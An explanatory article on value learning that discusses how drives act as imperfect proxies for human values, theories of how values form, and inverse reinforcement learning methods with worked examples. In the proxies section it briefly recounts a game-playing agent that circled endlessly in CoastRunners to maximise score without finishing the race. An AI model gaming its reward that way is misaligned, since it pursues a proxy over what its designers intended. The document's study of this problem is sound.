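# Recovering human values from behaviour when individual drives are imperfect proxies

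## Drives, values and the problem of inferring one from the other

Value learning is any method by which a machine learns what people value instead of having a programmer specify it. The usual evidence is behaviour, such as what people click, buy and eat, how they drive, and which of two answers they prefer. Behaviour is plentiful and partly reflects what people value, but people also act out of appetite, habit, fear and the wish to be liked, and they often regret the result. A machine that learns values from behaviour therefore needs some way to distinguish what a person values from their other motives. Researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values), economics and psychology all work on versions of this problem.

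Someone may scroll through social media in bed until one in the morning most nights and wish they didn't. A system that inferred preferences from the minutes logged would rank scrolling above sleep. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults that examined how much use is unwanted in this way. About 40 percent of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and about 42 percent wanted no change. The economists gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Although nobody was paid to use it, 89 percent did, and the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day relative to the control group. Participants would pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests that they were not already using their phones as they wanted. Using these results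 in an economic model of choice, the economists estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day.

The study recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, so the sample was not representative, and a guided survey helped them set their limits, which probably increased the tool's effect. Self-control problems also affected participants very differently, adding less than ten minutes a day for 22 percent of them and more than a hundred for 13 percent. A learner therefore cannot correct the log by subtracting a third of everyone's minutes. People can also overuse social media and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that single platforms give American users benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The problem extends beyond social media, since participants also named food,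 exercise, saving and work as things they do too much or too little.

### What makes a proxy imperfect

A drive is an internal signal, innate or learned, that pushes a person towards or away from something, such as hunger or the wish for approval. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing an action without working out its consequences, such as finishing what is on the plate or doing what colleagues do. People need such rules because, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, many everyday decisions are too hard to solve optimally with the computation anyone has available. These rules often work well. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) review evidence that automatic responses can beat deliberate ones when the environment is fairly predictable and the person has had practice. A learner that discarded all impulsive behaviour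 would therefore lose a good deal of information about what people value.

A proxy is a quantity that stands in for another and tracks it imperfectly. The objective is the ranking of outcomes that the person's values support, which the learner is trying to recover. A drive can be an imperfect proxy for the objective in several ways, which cause different problems.

The drive may correlate only weakly with the objective. People click more often on links that interest them than on links that don't, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a click may neither benefit the person nor reflect their values. Each observation then carries a little information, and a learner may make progress in inferring the objective by collecting many observations of different kinds.

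A drive may also be right in some circumstances and wrong in others. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. A host who takes this as a wish for more chips and refills the bowl may be making things worse for a guest who hoped to see it moved out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. The host can't tell from the amount eaten whether appetite is a decent guide to what the guest wants, as with the salad, or a poor one, as with the chips. Disgust may also have become a poor guide, over a longer period. The online essay *Preferences over non rewards* claims that our inherited disgust at certain foods and people no longer correlates with danger. That is probably too strong for rotten meat, but it fits disgust at strangers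 well enough.

Finally, a drive may carry no information about part of what matters, as hunger carries none about honesty. Even all of a person's behaviour together leaves gaps. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it by running away from one. The same is true of technologies and catastrophes that nobody has yet encountered. Measuring existing behaviour more precisely cannot fill such gaps, so the learner has to reason from other things the person values, such as health.

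A small flaw in a proxy can matter a great deal when a powerful system optimises for it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warns that even when a proxy is almost right, its optimum could be disastrous by the standard of the true objective. He gives the example of an artificial agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. The agent circled indefinitely, scoring highly, and never finished the race.

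### What the drives might be proxies for

A proxy has to be a proxy for something, and there is more than one candidate.

Innate drives are most obviously proxies for reproductive fitness, since natural selection shaped them by their effects on survival and reproduction. But fitness is not the person's own standard. A couple who use contraception defeat the evolutionary function of sexual desire, and few people would say that they have misunderstood their own values by doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this point against the shortcut of explaining human biases as sensible behaviour for an ancestral environment. The shortcut works only if human goals roughly match what evolution selects for, and they think this is certainly false.

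A second candidate is the person's welfare, meaning what is good for them whether or not they recognise it. Pain and thirst seem to be reasonable proxies for welfare. But records of behaviour don't contain an account of what is good for people, so somebody must supply one. People also knowingly give up welfare, as when a parent goes without sleep for a sick child, and it would be strange to call that a mistake.

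Considered judgement is what a person endorses on reflection, with time and information. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that algorithms should help people get closer to this kind of judgement. They reason that people make mistakes even in very consequential decisions, which a policy of leaving everyone's choices alone ignores. But people also want different things, so nudging everyone towards the same behaviour is not the answer either. The 31 percent figure for social media uses a similar standard, because it compares use with what people would choose for themselves in advance.

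The last possibility is that the drives are not proxies for anything. On this view, a person has hunger, fear, affection and other drives of various strengths, and "their values" is a name for the bundle. Drives can still conflict, but they can't be inaccurate, because they don't stand for anything else. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* takes a similar but not identical position. It identifies values with mental representations that encode the brain's value function, meaning its learned estimates of how good things are. The essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* instead treats the brain's reward signal as evidence from which people find out what they value. If that is right, a person can be mistaken about their own values, and a machine that reads the signal perfectly can also be mistaken about them.

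The choice between these candidates changes what "recovering values" means, including what counts as an error and which data are relevant. For the late-night scroller, a learner aiming at welfare would look at research on sleep. One aiming at considered judgement would ask the person, ideally when rested and informed, and one that recognises only drives would measure the strength of each drive. They could easily reach different conclusions about the same nights. de Font-Reaulx gives a clearer example, in which a person smokes because they falsely believe that smoking has negligible effects on their health, and would stop if they knew better. No amount of data on their smoking can settle whether an AI system should help them get cigarettes.

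*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that researchers often confuse the possible targets, and that the learning technique largely determines which one a system pursues. Standard inference from behaviour recovers revealed preferences, those implied by a person's choices. Methods that try to remove cognitive biases come closer to recovering informed preferences, or what the person would want if they were rational and informed. Gabriel adds that observing people cannot settle which target to choose, since they may be mistaken in both their actions and their existing beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. If so, even a perfectly measured preference of either kind would be another proxy for the objective.

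A person's considered judgement seems the most defensible target for a machine that serves one person. It keeps that person as the authority on their own values while allowing that they can be wrong at a given moment. But considered judgement is harder to observe than a click, and people may reach different conclusions depending on when and how they are prompted to reflect.

### A small formal vocabulary

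The scroller example can illustrate the few terms that the technical literature uses to describe this. There are three situations: bedtime, a rested morning and a tired morning. At bedtime the person can either scroll, which leads to the tired morning, or put the phone away, which leads to the rested one.

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, and it is the usual formal stand-in for an objective or a drive. Suppose that scrolling is worth 2, putting the phone away 0, a rested morning 4 and a tired morning 0. A discount factor, usually written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts when it arrives one step later. With γ = 0.9 the totals are:

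- scroll: 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2
- put the phone away: 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

Putting the phone away is better, even though its own reward is zero and all of its worth comes from the morning. De Font-Reaulx warns against confusing reward with total worth. Someone who gets a flu shot values it because they value not having the flu, not because they find being vaccinated rewarding. A learner that misses this connection cannot infer what else the person would do to avoid the flu.

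A policy is a formal description of behaviour that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This person's policy at bedtime is to scroll with probability 0.9. A planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use the planner to represent all of a person's rationality and irrationality, including any biases. Here the planner might compare only tonight's rewards and pick the larger one nine times in ten.

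In another pair that fits equally well, the planner counts the morning properly, with the same one-in-ten slip, and scrolling is worth 5 instead of 2. Scrolling now wins by 5 to 3.6, and the person again scrolls on nine nights out of ten. The first pair describes someone who is failing to do what they value, while the second describes someone who loves scrolling. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in general, behaviour alone does not single out one pair.

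A reward function may not be able to represent a person's objective at all. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions under which it can. Among other things, the person must either prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them, and their preferences must not be circular.

### Predicting, imitating and inferring

A system can use a record of a person's behaviour to predict what they will do next, to imitate them, or to infer the objective behind what they did.

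Kleinberg et al. illustrate the gap between prediction and inference with a fictional "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and keeps the shelves full. The owner cannot resist Doritos and used to manage this by buying only a few small bags. The pantry accurately forecasts how much the owner will eat, so it replaces the small bags with large ones, then stocks more large ones, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. More data would improve the forecasts without solving this problem. Kleinberg et al. compare inferring a state of mind to using sonar. A submarine's crew can work out an object's distance from the time a sound takes to return only if they know how sound travels in water, and inferring a state of mind from behaviour likewise requires an account of how minds produce behaviour.

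Imitation carries errors over in the same way. Many systems for reading X-rays learn from radiologists' diagnoses, so a system that imitated radiologists perfectly would also reproduce the errors they make when tired. Studies suggest that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25 percent more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but Kleinberg et al. know of no system trained on their diagnoses that accounts for fatigue.

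Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to infer the objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high total reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Optimality is a strong assumption, given people like the scroller. The reward function is still worth recovering because, in Ng and Russell's view, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

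The bedtime example shows why. Suppose the person really has the first reward function, with scrolling worth 2, and hands control of the phone to an assistant. If the assistant imitates them, it opens the app on nine nights out of ten and earns an average total of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 2.16. If it has inferred the reward function, it puts the phone away every night and earns 3.6. Now suppose the person buys a charger and keeps it in the kitchen. The old policy doesn't cover kitchen chargers, so the imitator has nothing to copy. The other assistant can work out that leaving the phone there leads to a rested morning, and how much that is worth. These are two of the cases in which Armstrong and Mindermann say researchers prefer learning a reward function to copying a policy: when the machine must outperform people, and when it must act in new environments.

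Some applications don't require recovering a person's values. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng use IRL to produce a policy that performs nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, and they acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover that function. This is enough for driving a car, where the aim is to match a good driver, but it doesn't help when the person's own performance needs correcting.

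It also means that good performance on familiar cases is weak evidence that a learner has found the right objective. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (2018) proposes a stricter test for any hidden quantity, which is that its inferred value should support good predictions across a wide variety of situations beyond the one that supplied the data. The two explanations of the scroller make the same predictions about ordinary nights, but they may well differ on how the person would respond to an offer of a tool that locks the phone at eleven.

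### Two questions

Can a learner infer the objective from behaviour produced by several imperfect drives, and what would it have to assume to do so?

The other concerns the combination rule, the function that turns several drives into one ranking of options. Suppose that a tired employee keeps accepting invitations because her wish for approval outweighs her wish for rest. A learner could reverse-engineer the rule she follows, but an accurate copy would give approval the same excessive weight and accept the next invitation for her. Alternatively, the learner could look for the combination of her drives that best tracks what she values. This may be the same task applied to more of her behaviour, since most of the evidence for the better weights would also come from her, such as what she says the morning after or which invitations she declines when she has a week to think. Charlie Steiner's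 *Training human models is an unsolved problem* (2019) identifies a related tension: psychologically realistic models of people tend not to have a part that anyone could identify as the values.

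## How drives arise and become values in a person

People are born with some drives, such as hunger, and acquire many others, such as the desire to clear an inbox. How innate drives lead to learned ones, and how either kind becomes a value, is still largely conjecture. The origin of innate drives is better understood, because there are good reasons to expect evolution to produce animals that pursue proxies for reproductive success instead of reproductive success itself.

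### Why evolution produces proxies

An animal that learned only from its success in surviving and reproducing would learn almost nothing. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, that signal would come too late to be useful, because an animal that failed to survive could not learn from the failure. Evolution instead supplied intermediate rewards, such as the pleasures of food and warmth. Sotala adds that organisms cannot observe how their actions affect their lifetime fitness, so they could not maximise it directly even if they tried.

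Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turn this reasoning into a formal problem, the optimal reward problem. An agent spends its life learning from a reward function r in an environment drawn at random from some range of environments. This produces a history h, the full record of what the agent did and what happened to it. A fitness function F, which the agent never sees, then gives the history a score. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score:

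r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h) across environments

Fitness is one candidate for r. To test whether other candidates do better, Singh and colleagues simulated a simple creature on a six-by-six grid, with walls dividing the grid into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners differ from one life to the next. Eating relieves hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty creature cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The creature lives for 75,000 steps and learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward.

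Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one differed from fitness in every row but one:

| State of the creature | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

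Rewarding the creature only for being fed worked very badly. Many reward functions did better than the best one that ignored thirst, and all of them made thirst unpleasant. This is probably because a creature rewarded only for food has to learn the use of water from meals that come many steps after the drink, whereas a creature penalised for thirst learns straight away that drinking was a good idea. The penalty helps because the creature learns slowly and its life is short. With unlimited time it would presumably make little difference, since the creature's learning method eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it has. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claim more generally that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, report that earlier work had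 already found such reward functions for agents with limited computing power.

The strength of the drive also mattered. Performance peaked when thirst added a penalty of 0.04 for a hungry creature, and only penalties close to that worked better than ignoring thirst altogether. Creatures with much stronger thirst stayed hydrated but ate too little. The best strength presumably depends on how far apart food and water tend to be, so a drive that helps in one environment could be harmful in another.

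It would also be hard to infer the purpose of the best reward function by inspecting it. Taken at face value, it describes a creature that likes being fed twice as much when it is thirsty as when it is not. That is probably close to an accident, because the creature was so rarely in a fed state that Singh and colleagues left those states out of their analysis of thirst. Human drives may well have similar quirks in situations that our ancestors rarely met. (Inverse reward design, a method for inferring what a designer intended from a reward function, deals with an artificial version of this problem.) The simulation shows that a proxy can be a better guide than fitness, but it is not evidence about how any particular human drive evolved because, unlike natural selection, the search tried every candidate in turn.

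Innate drives could contribute to a person's values in at least three ways. A drive could be part of those values, so that relieving hunger is one of the things the person values. It could be a training signal, which shapes values without being one of them, as gold stars at school might leave a child with a lasting love of reading. Or it could be evidence that people use to work out what they value. The role matters to anyone trying to learn a person's values, because a craving that is part of those values deserves weight in its own right, whereas one that is only evidence can be misleading. Several of the theories below give drives more than one role.

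### Drives as constituents of value

The most thoroughly developed theory of this kind covers bodily needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the body's tendency to keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within a narrow range. Each quantity hᵢ has an ideal level hᵢ*, its setpoint. They define drive as the body's overall distance from its setpoints:

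D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how sharply drive rises as the body moves away from its setpoints. An outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces D.

Suppose that n is 4 and m is 2, and that someone is three units short of food but not thirsty. Their drive is the square root of 3⁴, which is 9. One unit of food reduces the shortfall to two and the drive to 4, so the food is worth 5. If they had been only two units short, it would have been worth 3. If they are three units short of both food and water, their drive starts at about 12.7 and the food reduces it to about 9.8, so the food is worth only 2.9. In this model, food is more rewarding to someone hungrier and less rewarding to someone with another pressing need, provided that n is greater than m and m is greater than 1.

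Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that seeks reward in this sense will keep its body stable, as long as it cares somewhat less about later rewards than earlier ones. A version with separate time steps shows why. If γ is the discount factor and D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drive at successive steps, the total discounted reward works out as:

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping the later deviations small. If γ were 1, the second term would vanish, and only the starting and finishing states of any fixed period would matter. A week of starvation followed by a feast would then earn the same total reward as a week of regular meals.

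The theory also accounts for some behaviour that a simple thermostat would not produce. In an earlier experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents that could either start a warming response at the cue or do nothing, and the agents learned to start it. Reproducing a known result supports the theory less than a successful prediction would. The theory also makes predictions, including that animals can learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold, whereas a rival theory holds that anticipatory behaviour is only ever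 a reflex.

Later researchers have applied the theory more widely. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses it to explain how dopamine signals change with an animal's need for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines it with neural networks to model eating over longer periods. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends it to how the brain adjusts learned values to the state of the body. It is therefore the best tested of the theories of drives and values discussed here, but the tests concern nutrients and temperature, and it isn't clear what the setpoint for friendship or honesty would be.

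Even for food, the reward may not match the need. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses the taste and mouthfeel of food to estimate how much it will reduce a drive, because the nutrients take time to arrive. Very palatable food could then seem to meet a need that it doesn't, which would explain some overeating. The party guest with the potato chips may have been following such an estimate.

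The theory leaves open whether one learner handles all of a person's needs. In a single-reward agent, the needs feed into one total, as in the formula for D, and one learner tries to improve it. In a modular agent, each need has its own learner and reward, and a combination rule chooses the action. Separate learners have simpler tasks, since the one for hunger need not track how rewarding water currently is. But in the worked example, a hunger module would value the food at 5 whether or not the person was thirsty, so the combination rule would have to lower that value to 2.9 to account for thirst. A module also can't always ignore other needs. In the grid world, a hunger module would still have to learn that thirst prevents eating. Two agents with the same needs could therefore behave differently because they combine those needs differently.

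### Drives as training signals

Most of what people care about goes beyond bodily needs, and several theories hold that people learn to care about these things from innate rewards. In Sotala's theory, the brain groups situations that have led to similar rewards under a concept. Positive or negative feeling then becomes attached to the concept, and the person comes to value the concept and the situations it covers for their own sake. For example, someone who has often felt safe and well fed at home might come to value home even when they are neither hungry nor afraid.

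Sotala's evidence is indirect. DeepMind built an AI system that learned to play 49 Atari games about as well as a professional games tester. When playing Space Invaders, the system formed similar representations of scenes that looked different but were equally promising, roughly as the theory predicts for concepts. Feelings also spread from one situation to related ones, as when someone who has been attacked on a street becomes afraid at the thought of walking there. They also depend on the state of the body. Rats usually dislike intensely salty tastes, but when deprived of salt they want it even before tasting it again. This evidence makes it plausible that feelings carry the brain's learned estimates of how good things are, but it doesn't settle whether those estimates are the person's values. Research on motivation distinguishes wanting something from liking it, and Sotala ties values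 to liking because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture.

The theory also assumes that the brain encodes value in some identifiable form. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue against the view that particular neurons or brain regions encode value. They acknowledge that the activity of many neurons correlates with how much a subject values an option in a given task, but this does not establish that the neurons' function is to represent value. If they are right, a neuroscientist could not read someone's values from a particular part of the brain, though feelings could still guide choices in the way Sotala describes. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, accepts that people may represent rewards and expected values, but thinks that values can also lie in how a person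 divides up the possibilities. For instance, someone might never think of reading a friend's diary as an option, so a learner that looked only for the low value they place on it might find nothing.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed, does not require a single store of value. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes shards as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. In its example, a friend's smile triggers an innate reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to meet up or to tell a joke. After enough of these episodes, the person has a "friendship-shard", which pushes them towards spending time with the friend whenever the friend is nearby. The innate reward is the training signal for this shard, which is a learned drive and, according to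 the theory, one of the person's values.

This would explain why people are inconsistent from one context to another. The late-night scroller might have one shard that is active in bed with a phone in reach and another that is active the next morning. CHAI mentions that the theory explains a range of human biases this way. But a theory that allows any number of shards can explain almost any inconsistency after the fact, and it would need to predict new ones to be more than a promising conjecture. It also doesn't determine which of the scroller's two shards a machine should follow.

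A third conjecture gives innate rewards a smaller role. It holds that values are mainly concepts, such as fairness or loyalty, that people learn through language. Children learn them from their culture much as they learn other words, by picking up which ideas go together. The concepts then come to guide behaviour partly because innate rewards reinforce them, but also because people imitate what others approve of and can use a concept as a goal when they plan. People who are comfortably off spend little of the day meeting basic needs, so they have plenty of time to pursue such goals. The conjecture explains religious fasting well, because the concept overrides hunger and depends little on it. It is less able to explain attachments that form before language, such as a baby's to its parents. The neuroscience behind it is speculative, and researchers have yet to test the conjecture as a whole.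 If it is even roughly right, a learner that knew all of someone's innate drives would still know little about their values until it also knew their culture.

All these theories must explain how innate rewards become attached to their targets. Genes cannot specify which part of a child's brain will represent its mother, because that depends on what the child sees and hears. One proposed solution is proxy matching. The child starts with a crude innate detector, perhaps one that responds to a face-like shape, a voice and warmth, while its brain learns much richer concepts from experience. The brain then finds the learned concept that is most often active when the detector responds, and attaches the reward to that concept. The result can be more accurate than the detector, because "mother" will still be the concept that fits best even if the detector sometimes responds to a lamp or a stranger,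 as long as those errors follow no regular pattern.

Imprinting in birds is the obvious model for proxy matching. A newly hatched gosling follows the first suitable moving object it sees, which is normally its mother but may be a person if the gosling hatches in an incubator. Proxy matching can fail in the same way, because it depends on a normal early environment. If the detector's errors are systematic, the learned concept will inherit them. Crude innate detectors do exist in animals such as mice, which run for cover when a dark shape expands overhead as a diving bird of prey would. But it is still a hypothesis that the brain uses such detectors to pick out complex human values.

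### Drives as evidence about value

People often talk as if they could be wrong about what they value. Someone might say that they thought they wanted to be a lawyer until they tried it, or that they only wanted it to please their parents. This is one reason for the view, mentioned in the previous section, that felt reward is evidence about one's values. If so, people revise their estimate of their own values in response to pleasure or discomfort, as they would with any other observation.

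Suppose Anna dreads giving a talk and wonders whether she values public speaking. She starts out 50 percent confident that she does. She thinks she would feel dread with probability 0.9 if she didn't value it and 0.2 if she did, so her dread should lower her estimate to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 percent. But if she knows that she gets stage fright before anything in public, including things she loves, she might put the probability of dread at 0.8 even if she valued speaking. The same dread should then lower her estimate only to about 47 percent, because stage fright explains most of it. A theory on which drives only train values has no direct counterpart to this correction, since a training signal has its effect whether or not the person can explain it away.

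It is unclear what Anna is estimating. If she gives twenty talks and comes to enjoy them, she may have discovered that she valued speaking all along, or she may have acquired a new taste. The view requires the first description to be true at least some of the time, but it doesn't yet have an independent account of the values people are supposed to be discovering. People's reports that they found out what they really wanted are evidence that they think about values this way, but they don't establish that there was a fixed answer to find.

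The online essay *Value Formation* describes how a mind might use its own heuristics as evidence. It imagines an agent that has acquired many heuristics through a simple process of improvement, such as evolution. Each heuristic responds to one part of the world and prompts an action, and together they earn at least half of the available reward. The environment then becomes too complicated for fixed rules, and the agent develops a general ability to solve problems. Using this ability to pursue the original target directly would be inefficient. The agent may have no concept of that target, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes, and it would lose the practical knowledge built into its heuristics.

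The problem-solver therefore studies the heuristics. It tracks when each one is active, imagines other situations to see how it would respond, and infers what the heuristic tends to achieve. The employee from the previous section who accepts too many invitations might notice that she always says yes to senior colleagues but often says no to friends, and conclude that the habit serves to protect her standing at work. She can then ask whether going to yet another dinner is the best way to do that. In the essay, the agent then merges many such inferred goals into one objective, because switching between conflicting goals wastes time and leads it to undo its own work. Drives that were at first only evidence about the agent's values thus become, in a tidied form, part of those values.

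The essay points out that when heuristics conflict, their activation strengths need not be on a common scale. If one heuristic's strength ranges from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, the first will always lose, however much is at stake. The strength of an urge is then a poor measure of its importance, and copying the outcomes of a person's inner conflicts would mean copying the effects of arbitrary differences in scale.

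But *Value Formation* is a thought experiment about a simplified agent, with no simulation and no data on people. Its most doubtful step is the last, in which the agent adopts a single objective. An agent that keeps undoing its own work has a reason to coordinate its goals, but it could do that with a few rules about which goal has priority when. It is not obvious why it would need a single objective, and most people seem to manage without one.

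### Goals that people invent

Some human goals don't seem to come from any particular drive. A man named Bruce Masters holds the world record for the most pubs visited, at 46,495, and neither thirst nor a wish for company would have led anyone to predict that number. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, mentions the record in proposing a theory of how agents choose their own goals. The theory relies on prediction error, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward it expected. An agent should choose goals at which it expects to do better than its current estimate:

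U = V − V̂

Here V is the value that the agent would achieve in pursuing a goal, V̂ is its present estimate of that value, and U is how attractive the goal is. For a maze that the agent has mastered, V and V̂ might both be 0.9, so U is zero and the agent has no reason to run it again. For an impossible maze, V and V̂ are both zero, so it is equally unattractive. If the agent would achieve 0.6 in a third maze but has so far learned to expect only 0.2, U is 0.4, and the agent will choose that maze. Once it has mastered the maze, U falls to zero and it moves on. Gershman also describes a version that gives some weight to V itself, so that an agent with nothing left to learn would still prefer better outcomes.

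Gershman supports the theory with experiments on four- and five-year-olds. In one, some pencils were within easy reach on a wall and others required a jump. Most children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but those invited to make a game of it tended to jump. In another, children asked to fetch some stickers walked straight to them, while most of those asked to play followed a spiral marked on the floor. The children may have been choosing goals that would teach them something, as the theory suggests. Or they may just have enjoyed jumping, in which case an ordinary drive for movement would explain the result. Gershman acknowledges that the theory is not yet a practical algorithm and says future experiments are needed to test whether it predicts which goals people choose.

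If people do create goals in this way, no fixed list of innate drives, however accurately weighted, would be enough to predict what a person will pursue next. What the person already knows would matter too, since a goal that attracts a beginner will bore an expert. Gershman points out that some decisions, such as having a baby, change what a person finds rewarding. Even a complete record of someone's behaviour before such a change could be a poor guide to what they value now.

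## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour

To infer a reward function from behaviour, an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method needs:

1. A record of situations and actions, such as thirty bedtimes and whether the person scrolled or put the phone away. Most methods also need to know where each action tends to lead.
2. A family of candidate reward functions.
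3. A human model, meaning an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their behaviour. This gives the probability of each action under each candidate.
4. A rule for choosing among the candidates that fit.

The main IRL methods differ mostly in the human model and the rule for choosing.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell use the simplest possible human model, in which the person always takes the best action. They work out the set of all reward functions for which the observed policy is optimal. If rewards depend only on the situation, the current situation's reward is the same whatever the person does, so it drops out when actions are compared. In every situation, the observed action must therefore lead to at least as much expected future reward as any alternative. Oh's university lecture *Inverse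 Reinforcement Learning* gives the derivation step by step.

If we assume that someone who puts the phone away every night is acting optimally, we can infer only that a rested morning is worth at least as much to them as a tired one. Values of 4 and 0 fit, but so do 400 and 0. Values of 0 and 0 also fit, because any behaviour is optimal for a person who cares about nothing. Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward function that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible, which linear programming can find efficiently. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, the answer is 1 for the rested morning and −1 for the tired one. Someone who only slightly prefers being rested would get the same numbers as someone who can't function without sleep.

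The assumption of optimality also fits mixed behaviour poorly. If the person scrolls on 27 nights and puts the phone away on three, both actions have to be optimal, so the person must be exactly indifferent between them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar criticism of methods that require the observed behaviour to earn more reward than the alternatives by some margin. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the learner's description of the situation will miss things the person cared about.

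### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, the features might be miles of motorway and number of left turns, with unknown weights w₁ and w₂. If the driver averages six miles of motorway and two left turns per trip, their average reward is 6w₁ + 2w₂. A learner whose trips have the same averages earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are, so the method can match an expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward function.

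But matching the averages doesn't determine how to drive. A learner could match them by driving twelve miles of motorway and making four left turns on half its trips, and doing neither on the other half. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out that many policies and mixtures of policies produce the same feature counts, and that Abbeel and Ng offer no way to choose between them.

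### Boltzmann rationality

Most later methods use a human model that allows for mistakes. The standard one is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s. Q(s, a) is the total worth of that action under a candidate reward function: its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow if the person acts well afterwards. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.72, to the power in brackets. The sum covers every available action a′, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β, which is zero or more, sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

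In the original bedtime example, scrolling had a total worth of 2 and putting the phone away 3.6. The model gives a 50 percent chance of putting the phone away when β is 0, 83 percent when it is 1 and over 99 percent when it is 3. No value of β makes the worse action more likely than the better one. A learner that uses this model of human behaviour will therefore infer that scrolling is the better option for someone who scrolls nine nights out of ten.

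A smaller example shows how quickly a learner can become confident. Suppose someone spends each of ten free evenings either calling a friend or eating cake. Under hypothesis 1, they value the call at 2 and the cake at 1. Hypothesis 2 swaps these values. β is 1, and Q equals the reward because neither choice affects later evenings. The probability of choosing cake is e / (e + e²), or about 27 percent, under hypothesis 1, and about 73 percent under hypothesis 2. Each evening of cake is therefore e times as likely under hypothesis 2, and each phone call is e times as likely under hypothesis 1.

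The person picks cake seven times and picks the friend three times. The likelihood ratio is e⁷ / e³ = e⁴, or about 55 to 1 in favour of hypothesis 2. If the learner initially assigned the hypotheses equal probability, it now assigns a probability of about 98 percent to the person valuing cake more.

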